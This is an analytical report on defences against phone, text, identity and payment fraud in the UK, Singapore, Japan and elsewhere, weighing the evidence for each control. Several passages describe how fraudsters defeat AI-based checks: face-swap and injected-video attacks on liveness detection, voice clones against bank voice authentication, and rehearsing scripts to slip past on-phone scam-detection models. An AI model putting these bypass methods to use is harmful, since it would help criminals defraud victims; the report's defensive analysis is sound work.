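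The landline rule has probably moved some of the spoofing to UK mobile numbers. Ofcom exempted these because people take their phones abroad and ring home, and phone companies have told it that scammers may have switched to faking them. In early 2026 Ofcom asked the mobile operators to compare the number of calls arriving from abroad with UK mobile numbers against the number they knew their roaming customers had made. The arriving calls outnumbered the known roaming calls by about six to one overall, and by between about four and thirteen to one for individual operators.

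Ofcom concludes that scammers probably make tens or even hundreds of millions of such calls a year. Some of the excess is legitimate, because internet calling services rent out UK mobile numbers. BT objected that there was no definitive evidence on the scale of the problem. Ofcom gives no comparable count from before the landline rule, so the ratio can't show how many scammers switched.

The exemption will close on 15 July 2027. Calls that travellers make over 4G and 5G usually pass through their home network, which checks the number, but calls made on 2G, 3G or fixed lines may reach the UK through intermediaries that cannot check it. Under Ofcom's new guidance, the first UK company to handle an unverified call must mark its number as withheld but still connect the call, which is a weaker measure than blocking it.

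Which?, a consumer group, pressed Ofcom to look harder at blocking. Ofcom replied that phone companies could not reliably tell spoofed calls from those of genuine travellers, whom it did not want to cut off. It also rejected the live checks that Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia use to see whether a number's owner is abroad, because of the cost, delays and privacy risk. Some genuine travellers' calls will therefore show as coming from withheld numbers, and phones set to reject anonymous calls will not let them through.

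In Ofcom's survey, 24 per cent of people said they would answer a call from an unknown UK mobile number, and 17 per cent said they would answer one from a withheld number. If people behave as they say, scammers could make up for having their numbers withheld by placing about 40 per cent more calls, which costs little. The larger gain may come from making people who answer more suspicious, and from stopping scammers showing the name of someone in the victim's contacts. Ofcom forecasts that withholding the numbers could save millions or tens of millions of pounds. Scammers who use real UK SIM cards will not be affected.

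### Singapore's register of text-message senders

A text message can show a name, called a sender ID, in place of a number. Unless somebody controls these names, a scammer can send a text under the name of a bank. Singapore's telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), began a pilot register of sender IDs in August 2021 and set up the full register in March 2022, after a surge in text scams. Organisations registered the names they used, and phone companies blocked texts that misused a registered name, according to IMDA (2022). Just over 120 organisations had joined by August 2022. Joining was voluntary, so scammers could still use any name that nobody had registered.

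Since 31 January 2023, Singapore has required every organisation that sends texts under a name to register. Phones now group texts from unregistered names under the heading "Likely-SCAM", as IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* (2023) announced. IMDA had planned to block these texts after labelling them for about six months, but a later IMDA summary still described labelling. Nearly 4,000 merchants had registered by December 2023, up from 198 in October 2022.

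Officials have published two figures for the register's effect, both simple before-and-after comparisons. While registration was voluntary, scams carried out by text fell 64 per cent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022, according to IMDA. *Whole of Government Efforts*, a page by the government's anti-scam service, ScamShield, reports that scam texts fell 70 per cent within three months of registration becoming compulsory.

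The 64 per cent fall probably overstates the effect. IMDA also reported that texts accounted for 10 per cent of scam reports in 2021 and 8 per cent in the second quarter of 2022. If the total number of reports stayed the same, texts would have accounted for about 22 per cent of reports in late 2021, more than twice that year's average. The fall was therefore measured from an unusually bad quarter, and some of it would have happened anyway as the surge passed.

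The second figure is more convincing, because scam texts fell while other scams were growing. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scams and Cybercrime Statistics 2023* (2023) recorded 22,339 scam cases in the first half of 2023, 64.5 per cent more than a year earlier. Total losses fell 2.2 per cent to S$334.5 million. The register very likely reduced scam texts, but it had no visible effect on fraud overall. Some scammers may have moved to other channels, though case numbers might have grown just as fast without the register.

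Registration contributed less to later falls in scams that began with a text. They dropped another 65 per cent from 2024 to 2025, according to Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), but registration had been compulsory throughout both years. The ministry credited newer measures and stronger enforcement. Phone companies' filters may also have helped. They have blocked known malicious links in texts since 2019 and scanned texts for signs of a scam since 2022.

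The register does not cover texts sent from an ordinary SIM card, which show a mobile number and no name, as the law firm Rahmat Lim pointed out when the rules were announced. This may partly explain why texts impersonating banks caused a rise in fake fixed-deposit offers in early 2024, a year after registration became compulsory. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Combating Fixed Deposit Scams* (2024) describes the scam but not how the texts got through.

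Singapore is applying a similar idea to calls. When a major retail bank calls a customer, it sends a notification through its app, and police planned to pilot a single prefix for official calls in late 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

### Limits on SIM cards

Scammers who cannot fake a domestic number may use a real one instead, so several governments have made it harder to collect SIM cards in bulk. In April 2024 Singapore passed a law that covers the misuse of local SIM cards. According to a ministerial reply from the same month, reproduced in the Leader of the Opposition's *Trend in Number of Artificial Intelligence Voice-Cloning Scams* (2024), IMDA would soon limit the number of postpaid cards per subscriber. Police also ask phone companies to cut off lines they believe scammers are using. They submitted more than 9,200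 lines in 2023, up from about 6,500 in 2022.

A limit on the number of SIM cards registered in one name restricts honest subscribers as well as criminals. It can't stop a criminal who pays many people to register a few cards each, and it doesn't apply to foreign cards.

When a member of parliament asked whether scammers were using fewer local SIM cards since the new law, MDDI answered with the number of scams that began by phone, which fell 19 per cent from 2024 to 2025. The Singapore Police Force's annual summary shows that these cases fell from 6,739 to 5,477, while cases from the two largest contact methods, both online, fell by 30 and 38 per cent. SIM limits may have helped, but phone scams declined more slowly than these online scams, which the limits hardly affected.

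Hong Kong made people register SIM cards under their real names. Phone scams then fell by nearly 50 per cent between the last quarter of 2022 and the first quarter of 2023, to 597 cases, but police said it was too early to credit registration, according to The Star's *Phone scams drop in Hong Kong but too early to tell* (2023). Their caution was sensible, because the arrests two years later over the 400,000 Hong Kong SIM cards showed that registration had not stopped criminals from collecting cards in bulk.

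### Listening for the scam

None of these controls examines what the caller says. Phone makers and some operators, including several in South Korea, now offer screening that checks calls and text conversations for signs of a scam. Google began testing its Scam Detection tool on Pixel phones in late 2024. An AI model on the phone analyses the conversation as it happens and warns the user if the conversation matches a known scam pattern, such as a caller claiming to be from the bank and demanding an urgent transfer because someone has broken into the account.

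This method analyses the content of a call to judge what the caller wants, not whether a machine produced it. It can therefore catch a human scammer as easily as a cloned voice. Better voice generators do not make detection harder, because the scammer still has to ask for money or credentials, and usually has to give a reason for hurry or secrecy.

Scammers can get round a phone's scam alerts by spreading the request over several conversations, or by making the first call harmless and sending the payment details by another route, as the Arup fraudsters did when they moved from video to instant messages. They can tell the victim to ignore the warning, or to switch the feature off because "the bank's investigation" requires it. They can also buy the same phone and rehearse their script until it no longer triggers an alert.

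Legitimate calls that sound like scams may be the harder problem. A bank's real fraud team rings unexpectedly and talks about urgent threats to the customer's money. A real lawyer working on a takeover insists on confidentiality, as the fake one did in the Singapore case. Context helps to tell them apart, since a real bank does not ask customers to move money to a "safe" account, but the software has to pick up such cues from a few minutes of speech on a poor line.

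There is little published evidence on how accurate call screening is. Google's launch announcements gave neither a sensitivity nor a false-positive rate. A useful test would need recordings of real scam calls and of far more ordinary calls, including genuine ones from banks, debt collectors and hospitals. Until someone publishes such a test, it is reasonable to assume little more than that screening catches some crude scam scripts.

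The software raises privacy concerns because it has to listen to private conversations. Google says that the analysis takes place on the phone, that the company neither stores the audio nor sends it to its servers, and that the feature stays off until the user turns it on. This deals with most of the worry about interception, but it does not fully answer Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, who warned when Google previewed the feature in 2024 that it would lead towards scanning built into everybody's devices. Software that can recognise a scam could be trained to recognise other conversations, and a government could demand reports of them.

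Processing on the phone also limits accuracy. A model that analyzes one user's calls cannot detect that the same script has reached a thousand other people that morning. Phone companies that scan texts in their networks, as Singapore's do, can detect this, but only by having machines read everyone's messages. Where on-phone detection is off by default, the people most likely to fall for a scam may be the least likely to have turned it on.

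### Scams that never use the phone network

A WhatsApp call reaches the phone as encrypted internet data, so the phone company has no Presentation Number to verify, no international gateway at which to stop the call and no text to scan. Partly for this reason, Ofcom's rules on spoofed numbers apply only to calls made through the numbered phone system and do not cover WhatsApp voice and video calls.

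In Singapore, 89 per cent of scam cases in the first half of 2026 began on an online platform, and messaging apps alone accounted for 27.6 per cent, according to Marketing-Interactive's *eCommerce scams surge in SG* (2026). Scammers can also imitate an ordinary text without using the phone network's text service. Apple's iMessage delivers messages over the internet into the same app as ordinary texts, and the sender register does not cover iMessages. From late June 2026, criminals posing as courier companies used iMessage to reach people in Singapore, and at least 251 victims lost more than S$1.2 million.

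The phone matters more in the UK. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, attributes 17 per cent of APP fraud cases in 2025 to telecoms services, but 28 per cent of the losses (about £160 million of £576 million). Ofcom suggests that losses are higher because a caller can pose convincingly as a bank or the police. Better phone controls could therefore prevent some of the most expensive scams, and might also interrupt some that start online and continue with a call, but most of the money would still be at risk.

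Phone controls have a little indirect influence over messaging apps because a WhatsApp account needs a phone number. But that number can come from almost any country, and only WhatsApp can close the account. In 2023, Singapore police submitted more than 29,200 WhatsApp lines for termination, over three times the number of mobile lines they submitted.

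## Identity checks when accounts are opened

A scammer who has reached a victim, by phone or by app, still needs an account to receive the money. Many banks now open accounts for people they never meet. These applicants send little except pictures, so the banks depend on telling real content from fake.

### Opening an account from a phone

The applicant photographs an identity document, such as a driving licence, and then takes a selfie or a short video. The bank, or a company it hires, runs three checks. Document validation looks for signs of forgery. Face matching compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera, rather than a photo, a mask or a recording. Passive liveness checks only examine the picture, while active ones require the applicant to do something, such as turn their head.

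*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes how a live deepfake gets past both face checks. The criminal obtains a document with the victim's portrait and gives the portrait to a face-swapping program, which puts the victim's face over the criminal's in real time. The face matches the document because the program built it from the same portrait. The deepfake also passes the liveness check because the criminal is a live person who turns their head when asked, and the victim's face turns with it.

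The criminal also has to get the fake video into the bank's app. Holding a screen up to the phone is a presentation attack, which can leave traces such as glare. In an injection attack, software that poses as a camera passes the video straight to the app, so there is no screen to detect. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), injected video gets past commercial liveness products, including some whose makers advertise an active test.

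Defenders can look for fake camera software, or for the faint changes in skin colour that a pulse causes. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, also recommends unpredictable challenges with tight time limits, so that face-swapping software cannot keep up. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* tested random gestures in 108 live sessions with genuine users or face swaps. Some gestures made the swaps easier to detect, while others helped little or not at all. Companies have often chosen gestures by intuition, so a bank may be using ones that do not help.

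*Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) uses the small movements a phone makes while someone holds it up for a selfie as a check alongside the picture. An injected video does not come with these movements. But the phone belongs to the criminal, who may learn to fake the sensor readings too.

### What independent tests found

The best independent measurements come from the Remote Identity Validation Rally, a series of tests the US Department of Homeland Security ran in 2025. The department set a minimum performance standard for each kind of error.

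| Check | Products tested | Products that met the threshold for stopping fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Document validation | 7 | 2 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 |

The document checks had the worst results. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that the testers used licences from Maryland and California and forgeries supplied with the help of a government laboratory. One product rejected only 0.6 per cent of the genuine documents but accepted 13.8 per cent of the forgeries. Another rejected more than 97 per cent of the genuine documents and still accepted over 10 per cent of the forgeries, so a forgery was at least three times as likely to be accepted as a real licence.

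Criminals can also apply more than once. If each attempt independently had a 13.8 per cent chance of success, someone who sent one forgery to each of five banks using that product would have a 52 per cent chance of opening at least one account. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, since a forgery that fools the product once will probably fool it again.

*RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, from Biometric Update, reports that only one passive liveness product, made by Paravision, met the threshold for attacks. It missed 1.7 per cent of them and rejected under 0.5 per cent of genuine users. The other 11 passive products missed the threshold, while half of the active ones met it. Paravision's product chief concluded that passive checks are no longer the weaker option, but in these results that is true only of Paravision's own product.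 One active product stopped every attack but rejected about 6 per cent of genuine users.

These were presentation attacks, so the figures don't show how well the same products would handle injected video. Face matching did better, with 10 of 16 products meeting every threshold, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But accurate matching does little to stop a face swap, because the swapped face does look like the victim.

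### Voice recognition in telephone banking

Some banks let callers prove who they are by speaking. The customer first repeats a phrase or talks for a while, and software turns the recording into a voiceprint, a set of numbers describing how that person sounds. On later calls, the software scores how closely the caller's voice matches the voiceprint and accepts the caller if the score is above a threshold.

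Voice verification only works if nobody else can sound enough like the customer to pass, and voice-cloning programs are designed to imitate a particular person's voice. A fixed passphrase makes the fraud easier, because the criminal can generate the phrase in advance and play it over the phone. In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, got into his own Lloyds Bank account using only a clone of his voice and his date of birth.

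Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo tested an attack on voice authentication in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023). Against the weaker systems they tested, it succeeded 99 per cent of the time within six attempts. Against Amazon Connect, a commercial call-centre service, a single four-second attempt worked 10 per cent of the time, and the rate passed 40 per cent in under thirty seconds. The attack also removed some of the traces that synthetic-speech detectors rely on, so adding a detector would not fully solve the problem. Independent results for these detectors on phone audio are also lacking.

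Lloyds told Cox that voice was one of several security layers it used and that it had seen no synthetic-voice fraud against its customers. Layering is a reasonable reply if the other layers are strong, but a date of birth is weak because so many have leaked. Approval in the bank's app is much better, because it comes from a particular registered phone and the caller's voice no longer matters much.

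### Reading a signed chip

Many passports and identity cards contain a chip that holds the owner's name, date of birth and portrait. The issuing authority signs this data with a secret key. A bank's app can read the chip through the customer's phone and check the signature, just as software does for a file signed under the C2PA standard. A criminal would have to steal the key or break the signature scheme to forge a signature, and a better image generator would not help with either.

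A signature on stored data proves who wrote the data, but a perfect copy would pass the same check. More advanced cards therefore also hold their own secret key, which never leaves the chip. After the owner enters a password, the card uses this key to sign something new each time, such as the application itself.

From 1 April 2027, Japan will stop banks from relying on photos to check identity when they open accounts remotely, under a rule the government issued in June 2025. The rule ends the use of a photo of an identity document plus a selfie, which Watanabe (2025) describes as the most common way of checking identity online in *犯収法における非対面取引の本人確認の厳格化*, a lawyer's guide to the change.

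Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) explains the rule in its report on money laundering and financial crime, *マネー・ローンダリング等及び金融犯罪対策の取組と課題* (2026). It says criminals were opening accounts with forged documents that people could not tell from real ones by eye. The National Police Agency also said that forgeries were getting harder to detect in images and photocopies, The Japan Times reported. The official case for the rule therefore rests on forged documents, and the rule would make sense even without face swapping.

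| Way of proving identity | From 1 April 2027 |
|---|---|
| Photo of a document plus a selfie | Ends |
| Photocopies by post | End, with exceptions for people outside Japan's resident register |
| Chip data plus a selfie | Continues |
| Electronic certificate on the national My Number card | Continues |
| Original certificate by post, then a letter to the registered address | Continues |
| Showing a card at a branch | Staff must also read the chip |

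Japan still uses selfies in identity checks. In the chip-plus-selfie method, the bank can trust the portrait from the card's chip but has to decide whether the face on the screen is real. The method does make fraud harder, because a criminal needs the victim's card itself rather than a picture of it.

Other methods need no picture of the applicant. In the Japan Financial Services Association's *コメントの概要及びコメントに対する警察庁等の考え方* (2025), a moneylenders' trade body asked whether customers who keep their My Number card on a phone must also send a selfie. The National Police Agency said no, because the signatures of the issuing body and the phone's holder already confirm that the record is genuine and who sent it.

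The chip in a Japanese driving licence holds signed data from the day of issue, but if the holder moves house, the new address goes onto the chip without a verifiable signature. At first, drivers who had moved could not complete the check online. The National Police Agency then changed its interpretation, and banks may now accept the new address if it arrives together with the signed data. This saves honest people a trip to a branch, but the bank then relies on an address that no signature covers.

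There is little evidence yet on results. The FSA interviewed institutions that already read chips at their counters and reports that this markedly reduced impersonation with forged documents, but it gives no numbers. It encourages banks to switch before the deadline. It also says that criminals concentrate on institutions with weaker controls, so any bank that still accepts photos in early 2027 will probably receive a disproportionate share of forgeries.

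From April 2027, Japanese phone shops, too, must read the chip in a customer's ID or confirm the address by post when they sign up mobile customers in person, according to the Miyake law firm's *携帯電話契約の本人確認の見直し* (2026). Japan tightened the rules for remote phone contracts in April 2026.

### Accounts with real owners

Even a perfect identity check establishes only that applicants are who they say they are. Many mule accounts pass because the owner opens the account with their own ID card and face, then sells the login details or lends them to someone who promises a share of the money. These cases involve no forged document or synthetic face, so better AI makes no difference to the check.

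A Japanese law passed in June 2026 raised the maximum penalty for selling or handing over an account from one year in prison or a fine of ¥1 million to three years or ¥5 million, according to the FSA. For people who do it as a business, the new maximum is five years or ¥10 million. Courts can impose both prison and a fine.

The same law now also makes it an offence to pay someone, without a legitimate reason, to receive money and forward it, with up to two years in prison. This covers cases in which owners keep control of their accounts, so they never hand over a password and the bank sees its usual customer on the usual phone. Penalties are unlikely to deter owners who do not know that they are helping a criminal, like the account holder in the FBI's Missouri case.

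Company accounts add another difficulty, because a chip can identify the person who signs the forms but not the person who controls the company. The FSA looked at a group of Japanese banks and found that most took the customer's word for who controlled the company. Some had a policy of asking for evidence when they doubted the answer, but they had no clear criteria for doubt and had almost never asked. The FSA is considering requiring banks to decide in advance which companies must produce evidence. The Singapore fraud of March 2025 used a corporate mule account.

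Stolen cards and phones are a smaller gap because a thief also needs the password. But a scam caller can talk a victim into revealing it, or into holding the card to the phone and approving the application, and either way the signature will be valid.

Some people have no chip to read. Based on figures in Biometric Update's *Japan formally completes digitizing health insurance card, following EU nations*, about 99 million of Japan's roughly 123 million people held a My Number card in late 2025. Some of those without one can use a driving licence, and others can post an original certificate, which takes longer. Watanabe notes that some banks check many of their foreign customers with a photo of a residence card plus a selfie, and will have to find another way. People outside the resident register may still send photos, followed by a letter to the address on the document. A forger posing as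 one of them would need somewhere to collect the letter.

The gap can be much wider outside Japan. American driving licences generally have no chip that a bank's app can read, and many Americans have no passport. A US bank that required chips would turn away many honest customers, so for now US banks have to choose among document checkers like the seven in the government's test.

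## Delays, limits, payee checks and warnings at the moment of payment

Once a criminal has a working account and a victim who believes the story, the main remaining obstacle is the bank sending the money. The bank knows how the customer normally pays and can delay or refuse a payment that looks different, though it usually knows nothing about the phone call or video conference behind it.

### What the bank can see

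Banks check whether the payee is new and whether the amount is large for that customer. They also look at recent activity on the customer's account and at where the money goes next. It is unusual for a customer to raise a transfer limit, empty a savings account and add a payee within an hour. A receiving account that forwards every deposit within minutes looks like a mule account.

These payment signals do not depend on how convincing the deception was. If one man sends £9,000 to a mule account because of a badly spelt email, and another sends the same amount to the same account after hearing a perfect clone of his son's voice, the two payments look the same to the bank. The best possible accuracy of a voice detector falls as clones come closer to real speech. A payment check is limited instead by how much fraudulent transfers differ from ordinary ones, and a better clone does not reduce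 that difference, because the criminal still has to get the money into an account he controls and out again before anyone freezes it.

Criminals can also make their payments look more ordinary by asking for smaller sums, or by running innocent-looking transfers through a mule account for months before using it, which slows them down. Many genuine payments, such as the deposit on a house, look suspicious. Most controls ask the customer whether to go ahead, and then it matters again how convincing the deception is.

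### Payee name checks

When a customer adds a payee or changes a payee's account number, UK banks check the name the customer typed against the name on the receiving account. European banks have had to run a similar check on digital transfers since October 2025, according to the Dutch Payments Association's *IBAN-Name Check* (an IBAN is an international account number). The association's *Instant Payments Regulation (IPR)* describes four possible results: the name matches, nearly matches or does not match, or the bank cannot check it. After a near match, the payer sees the name on the account and can copy it. Unless the name matches fully, the bank must warn that the money may reach someone else, but the payer can still send it.

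The payee check targets scams where the victim means to pay one person and the criminal substitutes another account. *Confirmation of Payee* (2021), a review by the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees UK bank transfers, lists four such types: altered invoices, fake chief executives, fake police or bank staff, and people posing as other organisations. Together they made up about 35 per cent of APP losses in 2024, according to UK Finance figures in Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), a report for the same regulator. The check does much less to prevent the other 65 per cent. The victim of a romance scam, for example, usually knows the name on the account and means to pay it.

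A persuaded victim can get past a payee name check even in the scams it targets. UK banks told the regulator that fraudsters prepare victims for a failed match, often by telling them that the bank has just opened a new "safe" account whose name will not show up yet. Other fraudsters direct the victim to a mule account in a name that does match, and use the match as proof that the deal is genuine. Once the victim has saved the payee, later payments to that account trigger no name warning.

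The six largest UK banking groups had introduced the check by mid-2020, and the regulator collected their data from late 2019 to the end of 2020. Payments sent to the wrong account by mistake fell as a share of all payments, then levelled off. The scams that the check should prevent rose throughout 2020. Between the third and fourth quarters, less money from these scams went to firms that had the check and more went to firms that did not. By the end of the year, firms without the check were receiving more of these scam payments than the six big groups, despite their much smaller market share.

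The Payment Systems Regulator concluded that the check had probably prevented a larger rise. This is possible because 2020 was the first year of the pandemic and APP fraud of all kinds was growing. But the movement between firms is better evidence of displacement than prevention, since a criminal loses very little by opening a mule account at a bank without the check. The comparison also covers only two consecutive quarters.

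In 2022 the Payment Systems Regulator ordered about 400 more firms to adopt Confirmation of Payee, so that criminals would have fewer banks without the check to move to. Once the first group of firms had joined, coverage would rise from 92 to 99 per cent of Faster Payments. *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) estimates that the order would prevent £6.5 million to £19 million of fraud and about £2 million of mistaken payments a year, and cost firms around £20 million a year. The regulator thought its fraud estimate was much too low, and it also counted the distress that victims would avoid as a benefit. Of the 28 organisations that commented on the cost-benefit calculation, 11 thought it too favourable. Four firms argued that the benefits were shrinking because fraudsters had learned to coach victims past the check.

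Dutch results look better but come from weaker sources. Rabobank introduced the check in autumn 2017 and later announced that incorrect transfers had halved and that invoice fraud at the bank had fallen by 70 per cent, according to Finextra's *Rabobank and Friss unlock the value of Iban-Name Check for insurers*. However, Rabobank's start-up built and sells the check, and the bank did not compare its results with those of banks that lacked it. *IBAN-name check*, by PwC's consulting arm Strategy&, also reports a large fall in domestic invoice fraud at a Dutch bank, but fraudulent payments there moved to cross-border transfers. So the check probably reduces invoice fraud, but some of that fraud moves to payments the check doesn't cover.

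### Warnings

Most banking apps warn customers about scams before a transfer. Some show the same text before every payment to a new payee, while others show a warning only when software rates the payment as risky. A warning can stop a customer who already has doubts or who recognises the scam from the description, but anyone else can dismiss it and continue with the payment.

Axiom Economics gives several reasons why victims pay despite warnings. Warnings on routine payments teach customers to tap through them without reading, much as people accept cookie notices. By the time customers reach the payment screen, they have usually made up their minds, and many want to finish an unpleasant task. Scammers also use urgency and fear to keep victims from thinking carefully, and they pose as people whom victims normally trust more than a message in an app.

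Axiom Economics therefore recommends fewer warnings, aimed at risky payments, with an obvious way to back out. It also suggests showing some of them earlier, for example on the marketplace where a fake laptop is listed. According to the review, researchers have studied these ideas mostly in experiments, and behavioural "nudges" in other fields have often had small effects or failed to replicate.

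Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca (2023), in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era*, tested several kinds of warning in a randomised experiment. They recruited 15,888 UK adults online, of whom 8,958 finished. Each participant handled three payment requests in a mock banking app: an invoice for a kitchen, a laptop on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One was a scam with visible clues, and participants earned rewards for paying the genuine requests and refusing the fake one.

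The researchers randomly gave participants one of eight versions of the app. The basic version had warnings like those in real apps. Others added buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. Some added messages about how much money the customer could lose and how other people behave, and some showed warnings mainly on payments that an algorithm had rated as risky. The results for five of the versions were roughly these:

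| Version of the app | Paid the scam | Paid the genuine requests |
|---|---|---|
| Basic warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Basic warnings and exit buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Basic warnings, exit buttons and loss messages | 8% | 37% |
| Targeted warnings | No significant change | 65% |
| Targeted warnings and exit buttons | 4% | 50% |

Targeting the warnings did not reduce scam payments by itself, but it let more genuine payments through, presumably because people no longer saw needless warnings. The exit buttons accounted for most of the fall in fraud. Adding loss messages to the basic warnings cut scam payments by 18 per cent, but the messages had no effect on the fake tax bill. They also stopped working when the scam came third, after participants had seen them twice. The buttons kept their effect. With targeted warnings and buttons, 1 per cent of participants paid a scam that came third, compared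 with 18 per cent in the basic version.

The 4 per cent figure would be hard to reproduce in a real bank. The experimental algorithm raised some false alarms but never missed a scam, so the result applies only to scams that the bank has already flagged. Participants also knew that some requests might be fraudulent, and nobody was on the phone telling them to hurry. Even with the basic warnings, they left 43 per cent of the genuine requests unpaid. Those who pressed "save for later" were presumably counted as not having paid, but a real scammer would ring back the next day.

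Akesson and colleagues explain that a trial in a live app might need many millions of payments, because scams are rare and many go unreported. Their experiment is still good evidence about which design works better. A bank that shows every customer the same paragraph would probably do better to warn fewer people and give them a large "cancel" button.

### Limits, waiting periods and locked savings

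A daily limit blocks any transfer that would take the day's total over a set amount, whether or not the payment looks fraudulent. Customers can usually raise the limit. If they don't, the most a criminal can take is the limit multiplied by the number of days the victim pays. With a £5,000 limit, a criminal posing as a bank official could take £5,000 from a victim who discovers the fraud overnight, or £10,000 if the call runs past midnight. An investment scammer who keeps the victim's trust for thirty days could take £150,000.

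Customers can normally raise their payment limit in the app, so a scammer only has to ask them to do it. A cooling-off period makes the customer wait, often for 12 or 24 hours, before a higher limit takes effect. Banks can apply the same rule to new payees, so that a customer who adds a payee today can't pay them, or can pay them only a small amount, until tomorrow. These delays make the scam harder for a criminal who needs to keep the victim frightened and on the phone until the money has gone.

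A patient scammer can have the victim add the payee and raise the limit several days before mentioning a payment. The scammer can also use an account the bank already treats as familiar. If the victim has bought cryptocurrency before, a transfer to their own exchange account may trigger neither a name warning nor a waiting period, and the scam then continues outside the bank.

Customers can also lock part of their savings before any scam begins, and the app will not transfer that money until they unlock it, typically in person at a branch or cash machine. This stops a thief who has stolen the customer's password from taking the locked money, and it stops a frightened customer from emptying the whole account at home. But a victim who fully believes the scammer's story can still go to the branch and give the staff a cover story. The lock also protects only people who thought of using it, and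 those who never expect to fall for a scam have little reason to.

### Holds and calls from the bank

A cooling-off period applies to everyone who adds a payee or raises a limit, while a hold applies only to a payment that the bank's software or staff find suspicious. During a hold, the customer sees a notice that the bank is checking the payment. UK law has allowed banks more time for these holds since 30 October 2024, as Frontier Economics notes. The reimbursement requirement, which took effect the same month, gives banks a financial reason to use the extra time.

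Bank staff can use the hold to ring the customer and ask who suggested the payment, how they met, and whether anyone has told the customer what to say. They ask the last question because scammers do coach victims. For example, a fake police officer may tell a customer that the bank's staff are under investigation and that the customer must say the money is for a new kitchen. A good interviewer may notice that the story doesn't make sense, and can refuse the payment or bring in the police. But if the answers sound natural, the call can make matters worse, because the customer has now assured the bank that everything is fine.

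Customers may also doubt that a call from their bank is genuine. The bank can confirm the call through its app, as Singapore's major banks do, or ask the customer to hang up and ring the number on the back of their card.

### Freezing the receiving account

The receiving bank can freeze the money after it arrives. It can act on signals such as a sudden large deposit into a quiet account, an immediate attempt to send the money on, or a report from the sending bank or the police. The victim sees none of this. A freeze is the only control in this group that a persuaded victim cannot override, because the bank does not need the victim's agreement.

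Freezing stolen money usually depends on someone reporting the fraud, and a victim who still believes the story does not call the bank. A receiving bank that checks incoming payments without waiting for a report can catch some stolen money sooner, but it risks freezing an honest customer's wages or the proceeds of a house sale.

### Is it enough to buy time?

Jagtiani and colleagues argue that banks and companies should focus more on gaining time to respond than on predicting fraud perfectly. Deepfakes and fast payment systems have shortened many frauds from days to minutes, but approval procedures are still designed for staff who have days to respond. Fraudsters also change their methods, so models trained on last year's cases will miss new ones, and models trained on the same data will tend to miss the same ones. The paper recommends slowing down when there is uncertainty, so that a person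 checks a payment before the money leaves if it looks unusual or models give conflicting results.

The paper proposes a traffic-light display for a company's treasury department, based on how many payments are going out, who is receiving them and how the amounts compare with past payments. If the light turns yellow or red, staff call the person who requested the payment on a number already on file and record the result before releasing the money. The paper estimates that this adds about three minutes. It also recommends a call for every payment over $500,000, whatever the display shows.

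This procedure would probably stop many executive impersonations. The paper describes a case in the United Arab Emirates in which a bank manager approved a $35 million transfer after hearing the cloned voice of an executive the manager had spoken to before. A call to the number on file should have reached the real executive, who would have known nothing about the transfer, whereas a three-minute wait without the call would not have helped.

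The paper does not show how much fraud the delay prevents. Its account of a regional bank adopting these methods is hypothetical. It also cites UK figures for 2024, when APP losses fell by 2 per cent and cases by 20 per cent after banks had invested in monitoring and in interrupting payments. Those totals reflect every control that UK banks used. They also imply that the average loss per case rose by more than a fifth. Neither this paper nor Axiom Economics cites a trial in which a bank delayed some payments and not others.

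The closest experimental evidence on delays is for a "save for later" button, which Akesson and colleagues tested only together with cancel and call buttons. The buttons reduced fraud, but the time participants spent on each request, about seven minutes, did not differ significantly between versions. An easy way to back out may therefore matter as much as time to think, at least for people who already have doubts.

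Long scams are a much harder test. By itself, a hold saves the money only if somebody discovers the fraud before the hold ends. Suppose that half the victims of one kind of scam realise within a day, and that half the victims of another take sixty days, with the same chance of realising on each day. A 24-hour hold would stop half of the first kind and about 1 per cent of the second. (These figures are invented, and a hold might prompt some victims to ask a friend, but the gap is large enough to survive a good deal of error.)

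Axiom Economics rates how far several kinds of scam depend on rushing the victim. The table combines those ratings with the 2024 losses and the average loss that they imply:

| Scam | Losses | Average per case | Depends on rushing the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | £144.4m | £18,600 | To a limited extent |
| Impersonation, including fake executives | £113.5m | £4,500 | Yes |
| Purchase | £87.1m | £660 | Yes |
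| Altered invoices | £42.7m | £18,600 | Not rated |
| Advance fee | £32.4m | £2,200 | To a limited extent |
| Romance | £30.5m | £7,500 | Not rated |

Investment and romance scams together took 39 per cent of the money. An investment scammer does not need an immediate decision, and a victim who has spent weeks reading fake testimonials and watching a fake balance grow may see a day's delay as an irritation. Axiom Economics describes how a victim makes a small first payment, has doubts, and is then reassured by invented profits, which makes larger requests easier to accept. By then the payee is no longer new, so the bank has lost one of its most useful signals before the largest payments leave. Romance scams do use sudden emergencies, but the victim's trust may have taken months to build and will still be there after a day's delay.

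A call to the real executive can expose an impersonation, but a call to the customer does not expose an investment or romance scam in the same way. The victim sincerely confirms the payment, and there is no real fund manager or fiancé for the bank to call.

Delaying a payment can still help in a long scam if someone other than the victim uses the time. While the bank holds the payment, another victim may report the receiving account, or the receiving bank may notice that the account sends all its money abroad. Staff can also check whether a supposed investment firm has a licence. The bank can then use its own evidence to refuse a payment the customer still wants to make, provided it has a legal right to refuse and can judge the receiving account accurately enough that it will not often block real investments.

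## False alarms and missed scams: one calculation for both defences

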